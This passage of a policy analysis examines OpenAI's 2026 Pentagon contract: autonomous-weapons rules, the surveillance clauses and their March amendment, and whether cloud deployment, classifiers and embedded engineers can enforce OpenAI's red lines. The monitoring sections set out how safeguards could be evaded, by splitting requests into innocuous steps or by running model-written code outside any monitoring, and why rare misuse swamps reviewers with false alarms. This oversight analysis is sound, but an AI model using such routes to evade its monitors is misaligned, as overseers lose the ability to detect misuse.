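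How much the weapons clause forbids therefore depends on how many rules require human control. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted a national security lawyer, found no statute specifically regulating autonomous weapons, though the general laws on armed force apply to them. The specific rules therefore come from the department's own policy, chiefly Directive 3000.09.

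### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive is an internal Department of Defense order that dates from 2012. The version in force when OpenAI made its deal, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, was issued on 25 January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find, track and rank potential targets.

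The directive's central rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not ban autonomous weapons. Judgment is a looser standard than control, since a commander can exercise judgment in deciding to send a weapon into an area and then let the weapon select individual targets. The directive also does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for missing the chance to clear up ambiguities in the earlier version, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) also notes the lack of a clear definition. The government, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, has called "appropriate" "a flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons and situations.

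CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version of the policy did not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. Many people believe the policy has this requirement. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 rewrite imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

The directive does impose a demanding procedure. Developers must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to fool the system. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. Trained operators must be able to switch its functions on and off, and lawyers must review the weapon.

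Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military puts them into use. One of the three at the development stage is Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

Several kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects and not people;
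- supervised systems that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, with the same limit on targets;
- systems that use only non-lethal, non-physical force (such as jamming) against equipment.

The AI-guided laser in Michael's example of a drone swarm over a sleeping base would probably qualify for the second exemption if an operator could intervene. For other weapons, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for "urgent military need". The directive does not apply to cyber operations, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. A language model that summarises intelligence or drafts a strike plan for officers would often not count as a weapon.

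If the Pentagon wanted an OpenAI model to choose targets for armed drones without anyone checking each choice, no specific statute would forbid it. The directive would require testing, a design that allows "appropriate" human judgment, and either approval by the three officials or a waiver. If the project met those requirements, the department could say that no policy required further human control, and the contract's weapons clause would not stop the project, though Anthropic's proposed exception would have. OpenAI would answer that the model runs only in the cloud and that its own safeguards would intervene, but those protections are separate from the clause.

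The former CIA lawyer concludes that the weapons paragraph "effectively achieves nothing". This is slightly overstated, because the paragraph restates the testing requirement as a condition of the contract. Testing might keep today's language models out of autonomous weapons because, as Amodei said, they are unreliable. However, Pentagon officials would decide whether a model had passed, and nothing OpenAI has published gives the company a say in that decision.

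### Whether the contract fixes the present rules in place

One weakness of a contract that relies on the Pentagon's policies is that the Pentagon can rewrite them. In a Q&A published on Saturday, OpenAI said that the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", and that the Pentagon must therefore use OpenAI's systems in line with current standards even if the rules later change.

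Mulligan made the case for this on X. She said OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" wording but had required the department to "define the laws that constrained them" in the contract itself. "Because laws can change," she argued, "having this codified in the contract protects against changes in law or policy" that OpenAI could not anticipate. This can work in principle, because two parties can agree to follow a particular version of a document, and neither can then escape the agreement by publishing a new version.

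Charles Bullock, a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, replied that the department "can, of course, change its own policies whenever it wants". He said that nothing in the published excerpt obliges the department to follow its present policy on autonomous weapons forever. He was less critical of the surveillance wording, which he thought seemed to hold the department to existing interpretations of existing law. He said nobody could judge how firm the limits were without reading the whole contract.

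The published wording on weapons mostly supports Bullock. The opening permission refers to "applicable law", and the weapons clause refers to whatever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires". Neither gives a date, and the ordinary reading of the weapons clause is that it means the rules in force when the Pentagon uses the system. The surveillance statutes have years in their names, such as the National Security Act of 1947, but Congress has amended them since, and nobody would take the contract to mean the 1947 text.

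The sentence on testing is OpenAI's best evidence. It cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023, and states that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must undergo "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment. OpenAI could reasonably argue that this duty would survive a new directive. The Pentagon could reply that the sentence only describes what the current directive requires, so the duty would end if that directive were replaced. The date appears only in the testing sentence, not in the clause on human control.

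Mulligan has also said that OpenAI intended "all lawful use" to mean the law at the time of signing. Astral Codex Ten calls this a highly non-standard interpretation, and the lawyer its contributors consulted doubted that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed. OpenAI's intent would carry more weight if the Pentagon had publicly confirmed that it shared this understanding, or if the unpublished part of the contract specified the law as of signing. Tillipman says the public cannot assess how the supposed freeze on permitted uses works without the full agreement.

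Even if the freeze held, it would only preserve the 2023 directive, with its undefined "appropriate levels", its exemptions and its waiver. It would protect OpenAI against a weaker testing policy but would not ban autonomous weapons.

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a national security memorandum that told the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, the Arms Control Association reported. He gave the department 90 days, and one aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that a hurried revision might shorten testing or reduce the human judgment that commanders and operators exercise, and asked what the department would do to limit those risks (Gallego, 2026). The memorandum also calls for annual reviews of the directive (Small Wars Journal, 2026), so the policy that OpenAI says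 it has fixed in place may change every year.

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon ignored the fixed rules. Tillipman doubts that this would help much, because termination withdraws the technology altogether and comes only after the disputed use has taken place. OpenAI has not said what type of contract it signed. If it is a prototype agreement of the kind the Pentagon used in 2025, the parties have only the dispute procedures they negotiated themselves. Trump's June memorandum would make withdrawal even harder, since it directs agencies to write contracts that stop suppliers from disabling "mission-critical systems" without federal approval.

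### OpenAI's terms beside Anthropic's

The table compares what Anthropic asked for in February with the excerpts OpenAI published on 28 February, before the amendment. Anthropic's column is based on its public statements and press accounts of the talks, since the parties never signed the terms it proposed.

| | Anthropic's proposed terms | OpenAI's published contract language |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled out even where legal | Mass surveillance of Americans, including analysis of personal data bought in bulk. Fully autonomous weapons, until the technology is reliable enough. | No use. AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must pass testing first. |
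| Ruled out only where law or policy forbids it | All other uses. | Independently directing autonomous weapons. Taking over high-stakes decisions. "Unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. Domestic law enforcement. |
| Unknown | The exact wording of the last drafts. How exceptions for missile defence would have worked. | The rest of the contract and its type. Who settles disputes. Whether OpenAI's safeguards may block a lawful use. |

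Anthropic's terms were stricter in their contract wording, but OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, "including Anthropic's". It based this claim mainly on safeguards beyond the wording: cloud-only deployment, filters that OpenAI runs and updates, and engineers with security clearances. It also said that Anthropic had no equivalent to OpenAI's third red line, on automated decisions.

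Mulligan argued on X that usage policies "on their own, are not a guarantee of anything". She said Anthropic depended on them because it had already supplied the military with models that had fewer built-in safeguards. She was partly right, because Claude Gov refuses fewer military requests than the public model. Barak thought people at Anthropic had "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff", since a technology company is always somewhat dependent on how the department interprets the terms.

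Barak's point counts against OpenAI's contract at least as much as Anthropic's. If the Pentagon's reading prevails in practice, a company benefits from precise language, and much of OpenAI's wording is open to interpretation. OpenAI also compared its contract with "Anthropic's original contract", which the Pentagon was trying to replace, rather than with the exceptions Anthropic was then demanding. A company could have combined those exceptions with OpenAI's technical safeguards, but the Pentagon would not accept the exceptions.

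Tillipman explains why the Pentagon could accept OpenAI's approach but not Anthropic's. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself. OpenAI's agreement describes similar limits by reference to law and policy, which the government interprets, so the department runs less risk of a supplier cutting it off during an operation. The former CIA lawyer would prefer procedural limits. He suggests letting companies review new uses and withdraw from bad ones, and requiring meaningful human involvement in autonomous weapons. Letting companies review and withdraw would revive Michael's main complaint about Anthropic, that the military should not have to ask a supplier for permission.

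Field's article reports that the Pentagon had not given way. A source familiar with the Pentagon's negotiations with AI companies told her that OpenAI's deal was much softer than the one Anthropic had sought, and that every term in effect allowed whatever is technically legal. The source also said that most of the agreement was not new to other AI companies working with the Pentagon. Field observes that Altman's phrase "human responsibility for the use of force" is weaker than Anthropic's demand for human oversight, because someone can take responsibility for a killing afterward without having been involved in the decision.

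OpenAI spokesperson Kate Waters denied that the Pentagon had asked for mass surveillance powers or that the agreement permitted them. Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, wrote that employees should assume the company "caved + framed it as not caving".

A single unnamed source would be weak support for such a charge, but the public evidence on the lawful-use standard also supports it. In January, Hegseth had ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" wording. The published clauses follow that standard, and a Trump administration official confirmed that the agreement "flows from the touchstone of 'all lawful use'".

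The Pentagon may have conceded more on technical safeguards, although Hegseth had called in his memorandum for models without suppliers' usage restrictions. If the government agreed not to override the model's refusals, as Altman told his staff, OpenAI could in practice prevent some lawful uses that the contract permits. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* discusses Tillipman's question of which provision would prevail if the safeguards blocked a lawful request. The published excerpts don't answer that question, and OpenAI has not released the wording that gives it control over the safeguards.

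## Cloud-only deployment, filters and engineers: can they enforce the limits?

OpenAI's safeguards beyond the contract's wording matter most for uses that are lawful but cross the company's red lines, because the published clauses mostly do not rule out such uses.

### How a request would pass through the safeguards

OpenAI has named the parts of its safety stack but has not explained how they would work together on a classified network. They would have to handle cases like this hypothetical one: an analyst uploads phone locations bought from a data broker, then asks the model which phones were at two particular protests and where their owners sleep.

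The model's own training is the first safeguard. OpenAI trains its models to decline some harmful requests, and it said it would not give the Pentagon "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. The public version of ChatGPT refuses to help rank targets for drone strikes, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. A model like that would be of little use to officers who plan strikes, so a military version needs to refuse less. Whether it would refuse the phone search depends on where OpenAI sets the boundary and how the analyst phrases the request, which he could split into several harmless-looking steps.

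The next safeguard is a classifier, a smaller model that looks for forbidden requests or answers. Because it judges the text separately, it can catch a request that the main model has been manipulated into answering. OpenAI says it will run and update the classifiers itself so it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

When a classifier finds something suspicious, the system can block the answer, which prevents the misuse, or deliver it and flag the exchange for review, which only helps someone discover the misuse later. OpenAI has not said which its classifiers do on the Pentagon's network.

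The last safeguard is OpenAI's promise of cleared engineers to help the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". OpenAI's Q&A says the researchers will "help improve systems over time". That could mean they give occasional advice, although "in the loop" suggests they check flagged requests as they come in.

To apply the contract's limits, a reviewer would need to know facts such as whether the phones are American, whether the analyst has a court order, and whether a person will check the results before anyone acts on them. The request doesn't show these facts, and neither the model nor the classifier can reliably infer them from the text.

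### Who can overrule a refusal

Altman told staff on 27 February that the government would not force OpenAI to reverse a refusal. He also said the company would decide how to implement the safeguards, and which models to deploy and where, Goldman reported. OpenAI's post the next day claimed "full discretion" over the safety stack. The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) also mentions a right to install technical guardrails, but cites OpenAI as its source. When The Intercept (2026) asked for the contract language in March, an OpenAI spokesperson sent links to Altman's earlier statements.

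The "all lawful purposes" standard may limit this right. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the newsletter writer thezvi drew on public and private sources to explain that the Pentagon and Anthropic fought so hard over wording because both believed a supplier that accepted all lawful uses could not legally design its safeguards to refuse lawful requests. He added that this belief might be mistaken. If it is correct, OpenAI's filters can enforce the contract's limits but not add new ones, and the analyst's phone search goes ahead unless the law or a clause forbids it.

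OpenAI, by contrast, appears to believe that it can deliver whatever safety stack it chooses and that the Pentagon will respect the refusals. thezvi reports that others deeply doubt this. If the contract contains that promise, it would matter a lot, because OpenAI could block lawful uses that Anthropic had tried and failed to exclude by name.

Even then, the Pentagon could take a refused task to another company's model or let the contract lapse. Altman seemed aware of this. On 3 March he told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", according to Business Today's *OpenAI's Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026). On that view, OpenAI's freedom to refuse depends partly on staying ahead of its competitors.

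### OpenAI's comparison with its rivals

OpenAI argued that technical safeguards protect better than usage policies. A policy works only if the customer obeys it or the company finds out about a breach, while a filter can act on every request. This is true, but the company still needs a contractual right to keep the filter on.

OpenAI also claimed that other AI companies had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI did not name them in that sentence, but Anthropic was the obvious candidate because the same post compares its agreement with OpenAI's.

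Claude Gov refuses less than the public Claude, but the example in The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential* is handling classified information. Any model on a classified network has to do that, so the example does not show that Anthropic gave up safeguards against misuse.

thezvi describes a Claude Gov with much the same layers that OpenAI was advertising. The model could refuse. Separate classifiers could block requests or flag them for later analysis, and Anthropic's forward-deployed engineers, who worked inside the customer's organisation, could monitor queries. He sides openly with Anthropic, and he does not know whether its contract guaranteed these safeguards or the Pentagon simply allowed them. His account also fits awkwardly with the sworn statement of Anthropic's Thiyagu Ramasamy that the company cannot access Claude on isolated classified systems.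 Both could be true if engineers on site saw queries with the government's permission while the company outside saw nothing.

Scientific American reported that OpenAI, like Google and xAI, had agreed to loosen its safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported the same about a week before the classified deal. These looser safeguards weaken the contrast between OpenAI and companies that had "reduced" their guardrails, though they do not break OpenAI's promise about the classified network.

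Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to The Information, and that he later apologised for the memo. He also wrote that Palantir had offered both OpenAI and Anthropic a classifier to block certain uses. He thought Palantir had assumed that Anthropic's problem was unhappy employees who needed placating. The Decoder cites a person with knowledge of OpenAI's plans who said the company was not working with Palantir on defence. Amodei's complaint about Palantir's product is therefore poor evidence against OpenAI's own classifiers. OpenAI's account of the deal includes no test results for those classifiers, so evidence in their favour is also missing.

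### Cloud deployment and autonomous weapons

OpenAI was most confident about the cloud-only limit. It said its contract covers only cloud deployment, which "would not permit powering fully autonomous weapons, as this would require edge deployment", meaning a model running on the weapon itself. The two contract paragraphs it published do not mention the cloud, so the public evidence for this limit is also just OpenAI's own statement.

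Under cloud-only deployment, the Pentagon could not copy an OpenAI model onto a drone and send it beyond the reach of any network. A weapon that depended on a distant model would also be vulnerable to jamming and delay, making it poorly suited to tasks such as shooting down a missile. Bloomberg Government noted that a system on a cloud network is also easier to cut off if something goes wrong.

The same article pointed out that cloud networks can run automated decision-making systems. A drone could send its camera images to a data centre, where a model picks a target and returns the coordinates. If no person has to approve the target, the system is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, whose definition does not depend on where the computer is.

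Anthropic had rejected a cloud-only compromise for this reason. It saw the boundary between cloud and edge as "less a wall and more of a gradient", as The Atlantic put it. The military will want to keep its drones connected to data centres, since access to a stronger model makes a drone more capable. The Pentagon is also trying to move computing power closer to the fighting through its Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability programme.

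Models can also contribute to killing without controlling a weapon, as when the military used Claude to help identify targets in Iran. If officers approve each target, such a system is not an autonomous weapon. But their approval means less when the model proposes more targets and they have less time to check them, and cloud-only deployment doesn't prevent this.

The wording of OpenAI's red line also leaves room for interpretation, because it forbids using the company's technology to "direct" autonomous weapons. The Decoder reports that Sarah Shoker, OpenAI's former geopolitics lead, thinks the company could accept its models being part of such a weapon as long as they do not make the final decision. Under that reading, a model could find and rank targets for another program that fires.

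OpenAI said it was confident that its models could not end up powering autonomous weapons. The cloud restriction alone does not justify that confidence. It keeps the models from running on the weapons themselves and gives OpenAI a chance to monitor their use, but any further protection depends on how well the company can do that.

### An illustration: ten forbidden requests in a million

Monitoring is hard when forbidden requests are rare. The figures in this example are invented because neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has published real ones.

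Suppose staff send the model one million requests a day, ten of which cross a red line. Suppose also that a classifier flags 90 per cent of forbidden requests and 1 per cent of permitted ones. It would catch nine of the ten forbidden requests but also flag about 10,000 permitted ones. Reviewers would have to read roughly 1,100 flagged exchanges to find each breach.

The general formula for the share of flags that are real breaches is

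pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of all requests that are forbidden, t is the share of forbidden requests that the classifier catches, and f is the share of permitted requests that it flags by mistake. With p = 0.00001, t = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the result is about 0.0009, or 0.09 per cent. When p is this small, the false alarms swamp the real breaches even though the classifier is right about 99 per cent of the time.

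OpenAI could make the classifier less sensitive, but it would then miss more breaches. The table is based on an assumed review time of three minutes per flag.

| Illustration, per day | Sensitive classifier | Less sensitive classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests caught | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Permitted requests flagged | about 10,000 (1%) | about 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Real breaches among the flags | about 1 in 1,100 | about 1 in 200 |
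| Review time | about 500 hours | about 50 hours |

Five hundred hours is a day's work for more than 60 people, all of whom would need security clearances. If the classifier blocked requests instead of flagging them, nobody would have to review them, but it would refuse 10,000 legitimate military requests every day, and the military would soon ask for fewer refusals.

The example is too pessimistic about mass misuse because it treats each request as separate. A surveillance programme might send thousands of similar requests from the same office, and reviewers who grouped the flags by user would probably notice, which makes mass misuse easier to detect than a single bad request.

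The example is too hopeful in other respects. A 90 per cent catch rate is generous when the breach depends on facts outside the conversation, such as whose phones are in the file. An analyst could also ask the model for a program that matches location records, then run it on millions of people's records without using the model again. OpenAI's classifier would have only an ordinary request for code to check.

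Engineers on site can fill some of these gaps, because they can learn what a project is for, but the company's leaders may still not know much. Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. He said he did not know, The Intercept reports.

### The contract papers released in September

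On 8 September 2026, The Intercept published two articles with more evidence about OpenAI's safeguards, based on documents from its freedom-of-information lawsuit against the government. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a group that helped with the case, has put the documents online. Many are heavily blacked out, but they cover the four prototype agreements of 2025 and later amendments, including a document dated 27 February that extends OpenAI's work to classified networks. The Intercept has its own dispute with OpenAI, which it sued in 2024 for using its articles to train ChatGPT.

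The Intercept describes the February document as the latest version of the 2025 prototype deal, so the classified agreement seems to be an amendment to that deal rather than a new contract.

The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the 27 February version. Judging by the heading, this may be where the contract gives OpenAI control over its safety stack, or it may set out how the Pentagon supervises the system. The absence of such a section from the papers released for Google and xAI means little, because the government had not yet handed over their classified-network agreements.

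The government left more of the wording on engineers visible. OpenAI will place staff within the military to help government employees install and use the system. These staff may work in "warfighting support settings", which include combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare.

OpenAI had presented its engineers as a safeguard, and being close to operations could help them notice misuse. Under the wording The Intercept reports, however, their job is to make the system work for the customer. An engineer who spends months helping a command plan operations may be reluctant to report that command, and secrecy rules would limit whom the engineer could tell. Sophia Goodfriend, the Cambridge researcher, thought the papers showed engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on surveillance, targeting and killing. Her reading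 goes further than the clause, which sends engineers to commands but does not specify what they will work on there.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The most damaging passage for OpenAI is in an earlier amendment, P00003. The amendment lists what OpenAI must deliver to the Pentagon, including the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security problems. It defines these as models "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates", The Intercept found. A separate document, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to the contents of P00003 that day.

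Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute took the phrase to mean "little or no safeguards on the model". It could also mean only fewer mistaken refusals, which a customer could reasonably ask for, since a model that refuses requests containing the word "missile" is a nuisance to an army. The definition covers the model but not separate classifiers, so OpenAI could have supplied a compliant model and still filtered the requests sent to it. Even on the milder reading, though, the clause would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement of 28 February that it was and remained "unwilling" to remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work, because it would let the Pentagon demand a low refusal rate under the contract.

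OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had "never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". According to Evans, the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the Pentagon removed it before the parties signed.

The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

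Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to Emil Michael, then suggested that there might be "stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released papers and the real contract. He thought the document might be a draft but was not sure. He promised to explain fully how it came to be released, then stopped answering. Days later the Justice Department lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

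Bliss's denial is narrower than Evans's. The word "active" leaves open that an earlier contract contained the phrase and a later one replaced it, a possibility Evans ruled out. There was time for such a change, since the parties amended the agreement on 27 February and the Pentagon signed further classified-network deals with OpenAI and six other companies on 1 May (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*).

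The evidence fits two explanations. OpenAI may have signed P00003 with the clause in it, as a Pentagon lawyer first confirmed, or it may have signed a corrected text and the Pentagon's records staff may have released the wrong draft. The signature is on a separate paper, so it doesn't show which text OpenAI signed. Government offices do release wrong documents, and OpenAI's denial is specific enough that the right document could easily disprove it. But the Pentagon retracted its lawyer's confirmation only after a reporter had called OpenAI, and it had not produced the correct version when The Intercept published.

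The Pentagon clearly wanted the clause, since OpenAI itself says the department proposed it. The papers also show that the parties were revising their contract by 6 February, almost three weeks before Altman's 25 February call to Michael, which The Decoder describes as the start of a one-day negotiation. So the Pentagon had been pressing for a model that rarely refuses before Altman told his staff that the department would respect refusals.

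The 27 February amendment has a section with the same heading, on testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models". The government blacked out all the text under that heading, including any definition of how often those models may refuse.

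## The surveillance clause and its amendment on 2 March

### The February wording

On 28 February OpenAI published the contract paragraph on intelligence work, which set two limits. When the Pentagon handles "private information" for intelligence purposes, it must comply with the Fourth Amendment, three other named authorities and any department directives "requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose". The system also "shall not be used for unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", with the qualification "as consistent with these authorities". A U.S. person is, roughly, an American citizen or lawful permanent resident, wherever they are.

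Transformer found a weakness in each part of that sentence. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency believes it can buy Americans' phone data without a warrant, so its lawyers might not regard such data as "private". Almost any limit, such as confining a search to one city, would arguably make the monitoring "constrained" and therefore permissible. The closing qualification ties the ban to the same legal authorities that the government uses to justify its purchases.

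OpenAI's staff nevertheless insisted that the agreement already ruled out analyzing purchased data. Boaz Barak wrote that the Pentagon had not asked for help with bulk data from brokers and that "our agreement does not permit it". Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, claimed that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". She conceded that OpenAI could not stop an agency from buying the data, but said the contract made a ban on mass domestic surveillance binding. She did not reply when Transformer asked which part of it did so. Barak could not point to a clause either, and said the lawyers on both sides shared his interpretation.

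### Why the Pentagon can buy Americans' data

Mulligan was wrong about the law. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the government often needs a warrant to force a company to hand over a customer's records, but a data broker sells them voluntarily. In *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, explained that government bodies may lawfully buy commercially available information and that no law stops them from having AI analyse it, even if the result is in effect mass surveillance.

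The other authorities in the clause do not close this gap. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) mainly regulates how the government intercepts communications and compels companies to produce records, and buying data involves neither. Laperruque (2026) writes in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* that intelligence agencies buy the data under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order that sets out their general powers. Laperruque works on surveillance at the same organisation as Jain but was writing in a personal capacity. He adds that these authorities have rarely prevented large surveillance programmes. For a decade, the government used a FISA provision on business records to collect Americans' phone records nationwide.

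The law is least settled on phone location data. In 2018 the Supreme Court required a warrant for certain kinds of phone-location tracking, and Astral Codex Ten treats this as the main exception to the government's freedom to analyse data from third parties. But the DIA told Congress in 2021 that it buys bulk smartphone location data and does not think it needs a warrant. Laperruque writes that the executive branch has never published its reasons for believing these purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment, and that no independent court has ruled on them. The Pentagon can therefore treat the practice as lawful until a court rules otherwise.

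The purchases are well documented. The NSA confirmed in 2024 that it buys browsing data, and US Special Operations Command bought location records from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. Senator Ron Wyden, who exposed several of these programmes, said in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* that the Pentagon had bought and analysed "vast amounts" of Americans' data for years, and that anyone who denied this "simply doesn't know what they're talking about".

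### Altman goes back to Emil Michael

On Sunday 1 March, Michael defended the use of such data, writing on X that Anthropic had wanted to stop the department "from using any *PUBLIC* database" and that this would have hurt military readiness. By then, lawyers, OpenAI employees and customers cancelling ChatGPT had attacked the February wording. Altman approached Michael to rework the contract, according to sources familiar with the pact cited in Axios' *Scoop*. By Monday evening they had agreed on new language.

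Altman announced the amendment in a memo to employees on Monday 2 March, which he then posted on X. He wrote that OpenAI was "going to amend our deal" and that the new language would come "in addition to everything else", according to the text in Townhall. He also wrote that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". He said OpenAI had meant to calm the dispute and head off something worse, but conceded that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

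The memo apologised for the deal's haste and appearance, not for its content. Altman presented the additions as a way to make OpenAI's principles "very clear". Noam Brown, a prominent researcher at the company, was franker, saying that the original language had "left legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance, as TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* reports. Brown's version is more convincing, because if the February contract had already excluded purchased data, OpenAI could have answered its critics by publishing that clause instead of negotiating a new one.

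A Pentagon official told Axios that the added language proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". He said that the department was always open to reasonable discussion, and accused Anthropic of having "personal vendettas". His account is hard to reconcile with the previous Friday's talks, in which the department refused to promise Anthropic that it would not use Claude on commercial data about Americans. Three days later it accepted a sentence that explicitly mentions such data. Either the Pentagon gave OpenAI what it had denied Anthropic, or its lawyers thought that the sentence would barely restrict the department. Jeremy Lewin, the under secretary who had defended the original deal, said that the government "intends to honor the contract as written", so the exact wording matters.

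### Whether the parties signed the new wording

Axios reported that the parties had not yet formally signed the language. OpenAI gave a different impression in an update published that night, writing that it and the department had "worked together to add additional language to our agreement".

Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has published a signed copy of the amendment or said when they signed one. The classified-network contract that The Intercept obtained is dated 27 February, three days before the new wording. In September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the company's restrictions "are also reflected in our signed agreement". He then listed the three red lines from February but did not mention the March sentences, so his statement does not show whether the signed contract contains them.

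The parties may well have signed the text. They had publicly agreed on it, and refusing to sign would have embarrassed both. But the public knows the text only from OpenAI's update, Altman's post on X and the copy that Axios saw, and the Pentagon could dispute OpenAI's announcement much more easily than a text it had signed.

### What the new text changed

The amendment has two sentences. The first bars the Pentagon from using the system "intentionally" for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". It opens with "Consistent with applicable laws" and names the Fourth Amendment and FISA among them. In the second, the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people, including by buying or using commercially acquired information about them.

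| | February wording | March wording |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | "Unconstrained monitoring" | "Domestic surveillance", including "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" |
| Data | "Private information" | Any data, with a specific mention of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" |
| State of mind | Not mentioned | "Intentionally" and "deliberate" |
| Link to the law | "As consistent with these authorities" | "Consistent with applicable laws" |

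The new sentences do not contain the words "unconstrained" or "mass". Read literally, they protect individual Americans as well as large groups, which goes further than OpenAI's own red line. They also answer the most obvious objection to the February text by mentioning commercially acquired information. Axios noted that the February text would have left purchased location, browsing and financial data "up for grabs".

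Altman described the new language as an addition, so the February clauses presumably remain in force, including the permission to use the system for "all lawful purposes". The new sentences must therefore be an exception to that permission, and several of their words leave the exception's scope unclear.

### "Consistent with applicable laws"

The opening phrase may mean only that a ban on domestic surveillance is consistent with American law, or it may limit the ban to surveillance that the law already forbids. On the second reading, the sentence would add almost nothing to the lawful-use standard.

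The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, expects the government to prefer the narrower meaning. It argues that the government has adopted a lax view of what the law allows and has "fought tooth and nail" to keep the courts from examining it. Laperruque also objects that executive lawyers sometimes interpret the law in secret. In 2001 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote memos claiming that the government could legally conduct dragnet surveillance of Americans. Officials treated the memos as the law for years before the department withdrew them as unsound.

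OpenAI rejects the narrow reading. A spokesperson told The Atlantic that citing particular statutes does not change the agreed prohibition (*OpenAI Is Opening the Door to Government Spying*, 2026). The amendment's second sentence supports her because it mentions purchased data. Buying Americans' data is largely lawful, so a ban on only unlawful surveillance would have had little reason to mention it, and courts usually try to give every part of a contract some effect. Outside lawyers told The Atlantic that the update at least implied restrictions beyond existing law. OpenAI has the stronger argument, though deleting the phrase would have been simpler.

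### "Intentionally" and "deliberate"

Most critics focused on these two words because of what intelligence agencies call incidental collection, or gathering Americans' data while targeting someone or something else. An agency looking for terrorists abroad might tap an undersea cable that also carries millions of Americans' messages. It knows in advance that it will collect those messages, but by its own definition it has not targeted Americans.

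EFF points out that the government has relied on this distinction for years to maintain that it surveils Americans only incidentally. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which later helped The Intercept obtain the contract papers, wrote that the two words "leave a lot of wiggle room" and that the government would probably exploit it. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement lawyer, thought the new text was better than the old but said the government could "drive a truck through the 'intentionally' language".

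Laperruque shows how this could work with purchased data. If just one per cent of the prayer app's 98 million users were American, Special Operations Command acquired sensitive location records on nearly a million Americans. The buyers could expect this and still say they had never intended to track Americans.

The word "intentionally" also affects what OpenAI would have to prove. Lawyers distinguish between acting on purpose, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. "Intentionally" falls near the top of that scale, so it would not be enough to show that an officer had been careless about whose records the model was searching. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI told The Intercept that the word was "the get out of jail free card right there".

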